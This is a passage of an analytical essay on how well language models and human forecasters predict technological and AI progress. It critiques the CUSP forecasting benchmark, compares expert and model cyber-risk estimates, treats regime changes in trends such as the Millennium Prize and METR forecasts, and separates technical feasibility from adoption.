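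One set of questions concerns a December 2025 paper on opioid painkillers. The paper described drugs that act on a receptor in an unusual way and strengthened pain relief in mice without further affecting breathing. GPT-5.4 answered no when asked whether this result would be reported by that month, because the base rate for such a specific finding was low. It answered yes to the altered version of the question, chose the wrong mechanism and predicted a date of November 2029, almost four years late.

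The table covers all six models. The mechanism and date columns include only results published after each model's knowledge cutoff, while the two middle columns include all results.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Correct mechanism | Said yes to real results | Said yes to altered results | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 79% | 64% | 60% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 70% | 27% | 30% | 13 months late |
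| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 59% | 47% | 51% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53% | 19% | 23% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 47% | 18% | 22% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 43% | 93% | 91% | 4 months late |

Every model scored above the 25% expected from guessing on the mechanism task. On the occurrence task, accuracy after the cutoff ranged from 45% to 53%. Wu and colleagues add that always answering no would score 57%. That figure only reflects the mix of questions, since the answer is no for 3,656 of the 6,411. When real and altered results count equally, always answering no scores 50%, and the six models score between 48% and 52%.

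Design was also difficult. GPT-5.4 scored 5.0 out of 10 overall, but only 3.3 for how closely its proposals matched the method that worked. These marks came from an automated judge whose scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with human graders' scores.

### Why a sound forecaster would also look late

The central claim about dates has a serious selection problem. Every result in the set had appeared by March 2026, but the models didn't know this when they had to name a single date. A predicted date could be years too late, but for a result that appeared soon after the model's cutoff, it could hardly be more than a few months too early.

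Suppose advances of a certain kind have a constant hazard rate, and half of them arrive within 24 months. A sound forecaster answers "24 months" each time. Now suppose a researcher keeps only the advances that arrived within 14 months, the time between Claude Sonnet 4.5's cutoff and the end of the CUSP period. Half of these arrived within about six months, so the forecaster looks late on every advance, typically by 18 months. Claude's median error was 13 months. An unbiased forecaster could therefore look as late as Claude did, though this doesn't show that Claude is unbiased.

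Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their set reflects how they selected events. A fair test would list possible advances beforehand and follow all of them, including those that never happen. It would also let models give a probability for each of several deadlines, so a forecast could combine a good chance of early success with a long delay if the first attempts fail.

Another result suggests that the date task doesn't purely measure forecasting. Four of the models had cutoffs late enough that their training data could include some of the results, and all four scored worse on the dates of those results than on later ones. DeepSeek R1's date score, where 1 means the exact month, was about 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.33 after it. This is probably because a model asked for a prediction gives a future date, which is further from the truth when the event is older. One question, for example, asks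 for the "date in the future" by which an AI system will reach a score that a Google model had reached in June 2025. GPT-5.4's training data run to August 2025, so any answer after its cutoff would be wrong.

Wu and colleagues also compare the models with a rule that always predicts the average publication date of the events after the cutoff. On GPT-5.4's events, the rule scores 0.857 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.270. But nobody could have used the rule at the time, because it requires knowing when the events happened. GPT-5.4's events all fall within seven months, so anyone who knew which months could always guess the middle one, be at most three months off, and score at least 0.74.

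### Which findings survive

The occurrence results don't depend on a single date, but a false claim can be about as plausible as the true one it was made from. For example, one real result is a film that blocks about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference at a certain thickness, and the altered version changes the figure to 75. A careful forecaster would give the two claims similar probabilities, answer both the same way and get one of them wrong. The models appear to have done much the same, since each said yes to real and altered results at nearly equal rates in the table. The altered versions also count as false because the paper didn't report them, even though another laboratory might have achieved them.

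On a sample of 500 events, GPT-5.4 got only 60% of occurrence questions right even when it could search the whole web, including the papers that contained the answers. GPT-4o got 78% with the same access. GPT-5.4 sometimes found the right paper but overlooked the altered condition. A score near 50% without search therefore partly reflects how models handle fine details, and isn't good evidence that they can't judge what is feasible.

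The same results suggest that not all models expect too little change. Three of the six leaned toward no, DeepSeek R1 was balanced, and GPT-5.4 and Llama leaned toward yes. Someone using GPT-5.4 to screen research ideas would have more reason to worry about false positives than about missed advances.

The selection problem can't explain a contradiction in Llama's answers, because the contradiction doesn't depend on when anything happened. Asked whether each of 2,755 results would appear by a certain month, Llama answered yes 93% of the time, but its date forecasts for the same results were typically four months later than that month. If Llama's answer is that a result will probably appear by June, its median estimate of the date can't be October. A long tail of possible delays could make an average date later than the median, but that is an unconvincing explanation for a conflict across so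 many questions.

Models also gave the same few dates for quite different advances, which suggests that the dates were defaults more than estimates based on evidence about each advance. Llama's answers clustered around mid-2025, close to the middle of the CUSP period. It had the best date score of the six models but was the worst at choosing mechanisms, so its small median error was probably luck.

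The mechanism result holds up fairly well because those questions are only about how the advance will happen, given that it does. The contrast between 79% and roughly 50% is less meaningful because it compares four distinct approaches with pairs of almost identical claims.

Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o, giving both the same evidence on 100 AI results. People got 73% of occurrence questions right, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67% of mechanism questions, against 40%. Their date score was 0.65, against 0.54. These large gaps suggest that the occurrence questions aren't as hopeless as the decibel example implies. But people took part after many of the results had appeared. They skipped any they recognized, yet they still knew how far AI had come, while GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. People who suspected that an event had already happened also had a reason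 to avoid distant dates. GPT-4o was the oldest of the six models and predicted the latest dates, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer models.

One forecast question was not chosen after the event had happened. Wu and colleagues told six models that the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than all six models had predicted. This is a miss on a technology question, but it is only one event, with a horizon of about a month. If the record had stalled for two years instead, the question would still be open, and nobody could yet cite it as a case where the models predicted too early a date.

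CUSP therefore gives good evidence that these models' dates are unreliable, but only weak evidence that the dates are systematically too late. It covers findings published within about two years, not inventions reaching the market in ten years. All six models also have successors, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) used models to generate a year of future AI papers, choosing the teams, the earlier work they would build on and the contributions. The generated papers were less novel and less diverse than the papers people wrote that year. This offers weak support for Wu and colleagues' claim because it fits a tendency to stay near existing work, but a tendency in what models write may not carry over to the probabilities they give.

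### Smaller increases in cyber risk

Comparing a model's forecasts with those of human experts avoids the problem of events chosen after the fact, but leaves no outcomes to check the forecasts against. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked how much AI would increase the damage from ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and revised them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions in the roles of five different experts.

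Each estimate assumed a level of AI capability rather than a date. For example, an expert estimated how many groups would carry out such attacks if AI could solve a particular hacking task. Several of the tasks were beyond the AI systems of the time, so the experts and the model had to imagine a world with more capable AI, as they would for a long-horizon technology question.

The model's estimates of the probability that each step of an attack succeeds were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. Total risk is the product of the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. If the model agrees with the experts on the chance of success but its estimates of the other three are half theirs, its total is one eighth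 of theirs. In some comparisons, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's.

Part of that gap comes from extreme estimates. The experts' average was above the middle half of their estimated distribution because a small chance of enormous damage pulled it up. For example, if 1, 2 and 30 attacks are equally likely, the average is 11. Replacing 30 with 3 lowers the average to 2 but leaves the middle outcome unchanged. The model may have expected a typical result similar to the experts' but given too little weight to extreme outcomes, or the experts may have given them too much.

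The experts also became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, with a greater share of their estimates far from the middle. The model's estimates showed no such pattern. This is plausibly a weakness in long-horizon forecasting, because uncertainty should normally grow as conditions move further from anything people have seen.

The model sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one limited to an easier task. According to the prompt, the more capable AI could also do all the easier tasks, so its risk should have been at least as high. This is like giving an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, includes a check for this as one of four tests of a model estimator. Murray and colleagues also suggest explanations other than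 a reasoning error. Their ranking of the tasks may be wrong, and the experts saw all the tasks together, which would have helped them keep their estimates consistent with the ranking.

Nobody knows whether the experts or the model were right about the size of the risk. The experts were a small group who agreed to take part, and one gave a figure a third of the level without AI, apparently ignoring the information provided. The study compares people and models on only one type of attack, and the model is now old. Status quo anchoring may explain the gap, but the model may also have stayed close to the figures for a world without AI because they were in the prompt. Repeating the exercise with different starting figures would help to separate these two explanations.

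*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which used panels of models to estimate cyber risks, makes the disagreement look less unusual. In one comparison, a model panel differed from a human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. An estimate that differs from one group of experts may therefore agree with another. But this comparison was of probabilities, on which Murray and colleagues had also found close agreement. The tenfold gap was in estimates of quantities, so it remains unexplained.

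### Possible causes of conservatism

Forecasters may learn habits on short questions that fail on long ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* suggests this about people, with the example of a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% every year will have a perfect record and will outscore one who correctly says 2%. If it happens once in fifty years, the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.0200 and the second's is 0.0196, a difference few people would notice. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty years is 64%, so a forecaster who kept the habit and said 0% on a fifty-year question would be making a serious error.

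The same could happen to an LLM forecaster whose developers tune it on questions that resolve within months. Metaculus's standard prompt advises giving extra weight to the status quo, and the correction for hedging turns 20% into 8%. Either could make a system look anchored to the present even if the underlying model isn't. This cause is plausible for dedicated forecasting systems, but it doesn't explain the cyber estimates, which came from a general model without a forecasting prompt of that kind.

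Stale knowledge is a simpler explanation. A model that treats its knowledge cutoff as the present will underestimate how advanced technology is. In CUSP, letting models search for more information from before their cutoffs only slightly improved their predicted dates for later events. GPT-5.4's date score rose from 0.24 to 0.31, and Claude's from 0.27 to 0.28. Wu and colleagues conclude that lack of knowledge explains only part of the errors. But the models still lacked everything published between the cutoff and the event, so stale knowledge could explain more than this test suggests.

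If outdated training data were the main cause, models with older cutoffs should generally have forecast later dates. GPT-4o had the oldest cutoff and forecast the latest dates, but Llama's cutoff was only two months newer and its error was the smallest. The selection problem and Llama's favored dates make this comparison hard to interpret. The prompt for the OSWorld question gave the current record, but the models may still have underestimated how fast it was rising.

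Cautious training is the least certain of the three. Developers train models to avoid overstating things, and a model might extend that caution to predictions of dramatic change. But hedging toward 50% would raise a 5% forecast, making the model look bolder about unlikely inventions. GPT-5.4's tendency to answer yes in CUSP also doesn't fit a general reluctance to predict advances. A direct test would compare the same model's forecasts before and after this training, but neither CUSP nor the cyber study did this.

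Asking about several deadlines could help separate stale knowledge from a bias toward predicting little change. The fusion plant, for example, can open from 2033, with a hazard rate of 10% a year after that. A model whose knowledge is two years out of date might put the earliest opening at 2035. A model with the right start date but a bias toward predicting little change might halve the hazard rate to 5%.

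| Forecaster | By end of 2036 | By end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 34% | 77% |
| Knowledge two years out of date | 19% | 72% |
| Hazard rate too low by half | 19% | 51% |

The two models make the same forecast for 2036. For 2046, the model with old knowledge is nearly right, while the other is 26 percentage points too low. On real questions nobody knows the correct forecast, but an analyst can give each model a current summary of the technology and ask again. The 2036 forecast should rise sharply for the model with old knowledge and hardly change for the other.

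## Assuming that the pace of change will not change

A forecaster can extend a steady trend correctly and still be wrong to treat it as certain to continue. A regime change, which is a change in the process that produces the data, can mean that past rates no longer describe the future. Suppose again that battery prices have fallen by 10% a year for two decades. If the trend continues, batteries will cost 35% of today's price in ten years. If a new chemistry raises the yearly fall to 20% after five years, they will cost 19% (0.9⁵ × 0.8⁵). If prices stop falling after five years, they will cost 59%. Treating the trend as certain differs from status quo anchoring, which leads a forecaster to predict too small a fall even if the trend holds.

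The remedy in principle is to forecast separately for each regime and weight the results:

P(event) = P(regime 1) × P(event in regime 1) + P(regime 2) × P(event in regime 2)

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the pace of change will be ordinary, in which case an event is 5% likely, and a 30% chance that it will be faster, in which case the event is 50% likely. The probability of the event is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%, and 15 of those 18.5 percentage points come from the faster scenario. A forecaster who considers only the most likely scenario would say 5%.

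This error is hard to detect on short-horizon questions. Suppose an invention has a hazard rate of 1% a year, which would rise to 15% after a certain breakthrough, and the breakthrough has a 5% chance of arriving each year. A forecaster who ignores the breakthrough would give the invention a 1% chance over one year, when the correct figure is 1.7%, and a 10% chance over ten years, when the correct figure is 30%.

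AI progress is the best subject for studying this error because it has been fast enough that many forecasts about it, most of them made by people, have already resolved.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

Alexander reports that in summer 2026 "top human and AI superforecasters" gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The forecast has become well known because AI did solve one. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of seven mathematics problems in 2000, and by 2026 mathematicians had solved one. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved another. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof shows that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can sometimes "blow up". About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours,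 according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), and by December AI-assisted work had solved several of the problems.

Alexander doesn't name the forecasters, link to the question or give its resolution criteria. The 5% therefore can't be used as evidence against any particular model, and it is unclear whether models and people reached it separately. The criteria matter because the Clay institute accepts a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. If the question required all that within 2026, a new proof could not have qualified and even 5% was too high. The forecast looks wrong only if the question was about finding a proof.

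On that reading, if the ordinary pace of mathematics implied a 1% chance for the year and a much faster, AI-driven pace implied 50%, a forecast of 5% gave the faster pace a weight of only 8% (0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 50% is about 5%). Traders on Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, a play-money market, were somewhat less skeptical. In May 2026 they gave a 27% chance by the end of 2027, which at a constant rate means about 11% for the rest of 2026.

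The proof doesn't show that 5% was wrong. Someone who correctly gives 5% to each of twenty independent events will see at least one happen 64% of the time, and people looking for failed forecasts afterwards will find it. Sets of forecasts made in advance are better evidence. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores five pairs of predictions about AI, each with an easier task given about an 80% chance and a harder one given about 20%. If the outcomes were independent and the probabilities right, three or more of the five harder tasks would succeed only 6% of the time.

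Alexander claims more broadly that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though he adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. The list of failures he points to contains only human forecasts. Few model forecasts have known outcomes apart from the OSWorld-Verified miss and the late dates in CUSP. Both are short-horizon results, and neither shows whether the models missed a change of pace or extended an ordinary trend badly.

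Some unresolved long-horizon forecasts show the gap more directly, because they depend on whether the pace of change shifts. The rationale for the common cold forecast, for example, included no probability for a faster, AI-driven pace of research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander also asked for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander set these numbers aside because he thought the question was too different from those on which the systems had proved themselves. That is a fair reason to doubt the numbers, but it doesn't show that the right number is higher.

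### Human forecasts that were too slow

The largest miss on record also concerns an unsolved mathematics problem. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve such a problem, for example a Millennium problem, and their median date was about 2054. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares this date with the proof of September 2026. The 28-year gap makes the forecast look worse than it was. With a constant hazard rate, a 50% chance by 2054 implies about a 4.5% chance within the first two years, so a researcher with that median could have considered the event unlikely but far from impossible.

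Forecasters on Metaculus were less skeptical. In January 2025, 182 people had forecast on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, and the community median was 58%. The question allowed a solution by a human or a machine.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives better evidence, because the Forecasting Research Institute set its questions in 2022, before anyone knew which would produce surprises. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The four outcomes shared a cause, so they don't count as four independent misses. But the chance of all four happening can't exceed the chance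 of the least likely one, which superforecasters put at 2.3%, so bad luck is a possible but poor explanation. These are human forecasts about technology roughly three years ahead, which makes them some of the most relevant evidence available.

Todd's scoring covers a shorter period but includes an account of the reasoning. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI, which regularly collects forecasts from experts and superforecasters. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of $90 billion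 by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses, and only the second involves a change in the pace of progress. First, he misread steady growth by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small, when it was a doubling and the same growth would later take a score from 10% to 20%. Second, progress seemed to have sped up after 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

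A forecaster who is unsure which trend will hold can defend a single number halfway between the two, but that number will be wrong under either trend. For example, if one trend means a fourfold gain in two years and the other means sixteenfold, the halfway forecast is eightfold. The range around the number has to reflect the uncertainty, and on these two benchmarks the outcome fell outside Todd's range. He also admits that he gave too little weight to a third possibility, that progress would speed up again.

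Todd's record is better than a list of his misses suggests. Three of his formal forecasts were within his ranges, and his median of $225 billion for revenue at leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The misses on mathematics and programming also came from the same generation of models, so they are closer to one large surprise than two.

Todd calls his 7% forecast for a Millennium problem being solved by December 2027 "woefully off", which may be too harsh. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the panel's question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay institute said so. The September 2026 proof can't meet the two-year rule before September 2028. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 almost entirely because of that rule, and his low forecast is very likely to be right despite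 the proof. If Todd was answering the same question, his low forecast is very likely to be right too. A similar Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030. Several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's agents, so that question may not resolve cleanly either.

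### What forecasters expected after the next step

Forecasts for two points in time can show whether people expect the pace to change. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected the record at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is a doubling about every seven months, and at that pace AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years.

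The experts' forecasts therefore implied that progress would slow. Superforecasters, who predicted 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028, expected a much milder slowdown. Progress could slow, since benchmarks saturate and money runs out. But the panelists may not have meant to predict this, because the medians for two questions needn't match any one person's view. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

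Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, tried more deliberately to allow for a change of pace, but her forecast was still too low. In January 2026, the best model could complete five-hour tasks about half the time. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that recent progress was faster and forecast 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. A month later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours.

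The 12-hour estimate is weak evidence by itself because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end would mean almost no progress. Cotra relies more on the fact that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Still, her revision is itself a forecast, based on two months of news, and METR may struggle to build tasks long enough to check it.

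### Forecasts that expected too much

Too much attention to the misses above would suggest that a forecaster should simply assume faster progress. A survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, shows why that would be a mistake. They made forecasts for the end of 2025, and half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results:

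| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
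| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

In the same year, the same forecasters expected too much on some questions and too little on others. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, though their arguments were sensible. Companies worked hard on it, its tasks suited the new reasoning models, and benchmark scores often rise quickly through the middle of their range. Epoch AI accepts all three arguments and still can't fully explain why the score stopped near 81%. Between them, the tested models had solved 87% of the problems, so flawed questions probably weren't the limit. Their Cybench forecasts were too low, and many had thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

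The median revenue forecast was too low for two reasons. It was 3.4 times the figure in the survey, but that figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion, and 3.4 times that is $21.8 billion, so the old starting point accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion gap. Only the rest of the gap reflects a missed change of pace, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year and many respondents had expected the usual twofold or threefold growth.

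Cotra finished third in the survey. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, overestimated more consistently. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding work and becomes superintelligent in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with the pace they had predicted. For example, they predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion at publication to $500 billion in June 2025. It reached $500 billion in October, after about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. They also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was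 slightly ahead of the scenario.

Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July 2026 they had raised this to about 75% based on more data. The estimate depends on how they combine the individual predictions. Averaging them, which they consider a worse method, gave 75% even in February. The result for coding tasks depends on which curve counts as the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as their central model predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as a published graph that contained an error.

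These grades are less damaging and less informative than they appear. As Todd points out, the scenario showed the course its creators thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. Dates for new technology have a long tail of possible delays, so the technology will usually arrive later than the single most likely date. The grades also cover only a year from before AI does the coding, so they can't test *AI 2027*'s central claim that the pace will change sharply once it does. Simply extending the 65% would put the rise to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

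Famous public predictions have done worse. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The misses include predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would write 90% of code by that year. The sample is tiny, and the site picks the most publicized claims. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, so this record can be consistent with Todd's finding that AI executives were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. One miss, the 2016 prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, had a much longer horizon of five years.

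### Benchmarks and real tasks

Forecasts of AI progress could also be accurate for benchmarks but too high for real-world performance. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high for both. For the best AI on September 1, Naam's benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure (so about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

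Two measures can differ greatly in level and still grow at the same pace. If real tasks were always 33 times shorter, both measures would double at the same time, so a correct forecast of one doubling would be correct for the other. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but data of this kind could show that a forecaster had extended the wrong trend.

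Naam answers several objections. A serious one is that some tasks inside a company may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% were impossible, it could never reach 80%. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam can't rule that out, since Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

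His argument still leaves the earlier forecasts too low, because the panelists who expected three hours on METR's benchmark were forecasting the benchmark itself. But it does mean that a forecaster can't treat faster-than-expected progress on benchmarks as proof that everything downstream is also ahead of schedule.

### Estimating the chance of a break

The mixture formula is easy to apply, but the probability of each regime is hard to estimate. The obvious starting point is how often breaks in the trend have happened. METR's measurements show roughly steady doubling from 2019 through 2025, with perhaps one speed-up, around 2024. One break in six years suggests a chance of about 17% a year, but it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in two centuries to nearly one a year. It is also debatable whether the speed-up was a break at all.

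Other technologies would supply more examples, but the forecaster would have to decide which ones are comparable. Mayland had the same difficulty with the Millennium problems. He rejected "one solution in 25 years" as the base rate because mathematicians had been working on these problems for about a century on average. That makes one solution in 700 problem-years, or a bit under a 1% chance each year that one of the six open problems will be solved. Neither rate accounts for the effect of thousands of AI agents starting to work on them.

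Leading indicators can help forecasters anticipate a change of pace. Early in 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland made this the biggest factor in his forecast and gave a 40% probability by 2030, twice the panel's median of 20%. He thought the other panelists might not have seen the statement, or might have been put off by the Clay institute's rules. OpenAI's proof came about twenty months after Hassabis spoke.

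An indicator of a change in pace should move a forecast less if it also appears often when no change follows. Suppose a forecaster gives a faster regime a 10% chance, and executives are three times as likely to make such a statement if that regime is coming. The statement then raises the chance of the faster regime to 25%. If the event has a 1% chance in the ordinary regime and a 50% chance in the faster one, the forecast rises from 5.9% to 13%. But if executives make such statements nearly as often when nothing is coming, as the failed predictions above suggest some do, the forecast should hardly move. Measurements are harder to inflate than statements. Naam himself cites METR's finding, from Anthropic's internal data, that the company's models are speeding up AI progress.

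Writing out scenarios forces a forecaster to give each regime some probability, but the scenarios may all share an assumption that nobody notices. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch describes such a case in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*. When the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable, Schwarz built a set of scenarios from 33 forecasts by his company's system. In basically all of them, Americans got access back before foreigners did, but everyone actually got it back at once. Schwarz accepts that he may just have been unlucky, since one outcome can't show whether the scenarios were flawed, but he thinks they had a common flaw. This was a short-horizon political question. Scenarios for a ten-year question would have more assumptions to share, so there would be more reason to keep some probability for a future that none of them describes.

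### Testing models on breaks

Schwarz also reports that one of the best forecasters he has worked with expects to lose to FutureSearch's system on ordinary near-term questions but to have a huge edge in a world that AI has transformed. The argument is that models learn to predict from past events and, like human forecasters, tend to rely on how the last ten similar cases turned out. Cases from before a regime change are a poor guide to what happens after it. Schwarz thinks models will learn to handle this too, and notes that people aren't especially good at imagining such a world either. He admits that this is hard to test.

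Replaying a game is one way around the problem. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study forecasts about cause and effect. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, so they see a range of outcomes, whereas history gives only one. The same method could test forecasts of a break in the pace of change. If an early discovery transforms the economy in 30% of replays, a model that reads the saved game and forecasts steady growth is measurably wrong, and so is one that gives the transformation an 80% chance. Skill at forecasting a game with fixed rules may not carry over to technology, which is hard to forecast partly because nobody has a list of the possible discoveries.

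Real history is harder to use. A researcher could take a model whose knowledge ends before a known break, such as the speed-up in AI after 2024, and ask it to forecast the following years. But choosing only trends that broke would repeat the selection problem in CUSP, and a model that predicted a break in every trend would get an excellent score. The test would also need trends that looked ready to break but didn't.

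## Confusing what is possible with what will be used

A forecaster can correctly judge how fast a technology will be developed and still be badly wrong about how many people will use it. The mistake is to answer a question about adoption with the probability that the technology will be feasible, or the reverse. Most of the evidence on the gap between feasibility and adoption comes from economic history, surveys and human forecasts, and very little comes from language models.

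### Five stages of a technology

A technology question can ask about any of five stages. A device implanted in the body to replace kidney dialysis makes a convenient example.

| Stage | What it would mean for the artificial kidney | What usually decides whether a technology gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | Nothing in physics or biology rules it out | Scientific knowledge |
| Shown once | It keeps one patient off dialysis for a month | Engineering and research money |
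| On sale | Hospitals can buy it | Safety approval, manufacturing cost |
| Widely used | Most patients who would need dialysis have one | Price, insurance, trained surgeons, habit |
| Measurable effects | Deaths from kidney failure fall | How much better it is than dialysis, and whether something else becomes the limit |

For any given deadline, none of the first four stages can be more likely than the one before it. The last two can come in either order, because a device might already reduce deaths when only a fifth of patients have it.

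Success at one stage may be weak evidence of success at the next. Researchers can choose the healthiest patient, ignore the cost and try again after a failure, but a manufacturer can't. Even when a new product is better and cheaper, people take time to replace what they own. Suppose furnaces last 20 years and people replace only the worn-out ones, so 5% of homes buy a furnace each year. If every buyer immediately chose a new type, it would reach half of homes in ten years. If its share of sales instead rose evenly from zero to 100% over ten years, it would take fifteen years to reach half.

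### How far apart the answers can be

Suppose a forecaster gives the artificial kidney an 80% chance of a successful demonstration by 2032. If that happens, the chance that hospitals can buy it by 2035 is 60%, and if they can, the chance that most patients have one by 2040 is 25%. The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 12%.

A model can err by answering 80% when the question is about majority use, or 12% when it is about a demonstration, perhaps after a long and sensible discussion of insurance and surgeons. Both answers are 68 percentage points off, and each adds 0.46 (0.68 squared) to the expected Brier score. The pessimistic error may be discovered by 2032, but the optimistic one could go unnoticed until 2040. A successful demonstration in the meantime would seem to confirm the optimistic forecast.

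The 12% excludes cases where a device misses one of the earlier dates but catches up. If this happens in 5% of the other 52% of cases, it adds 2.6 percentage points.

If the forecaster ignores this late route, news about one stage should barely change the forecast for the other. A successful demonstration would raise the chance of majority use from 12% to only 15% (0.6 × 0.25). Learning that most patients would not have the device in 2040 would lower the chance of a demonstration by 2032 from 80% to only 77% (0.68 / 0.88).

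### Electric motors and cultured meat

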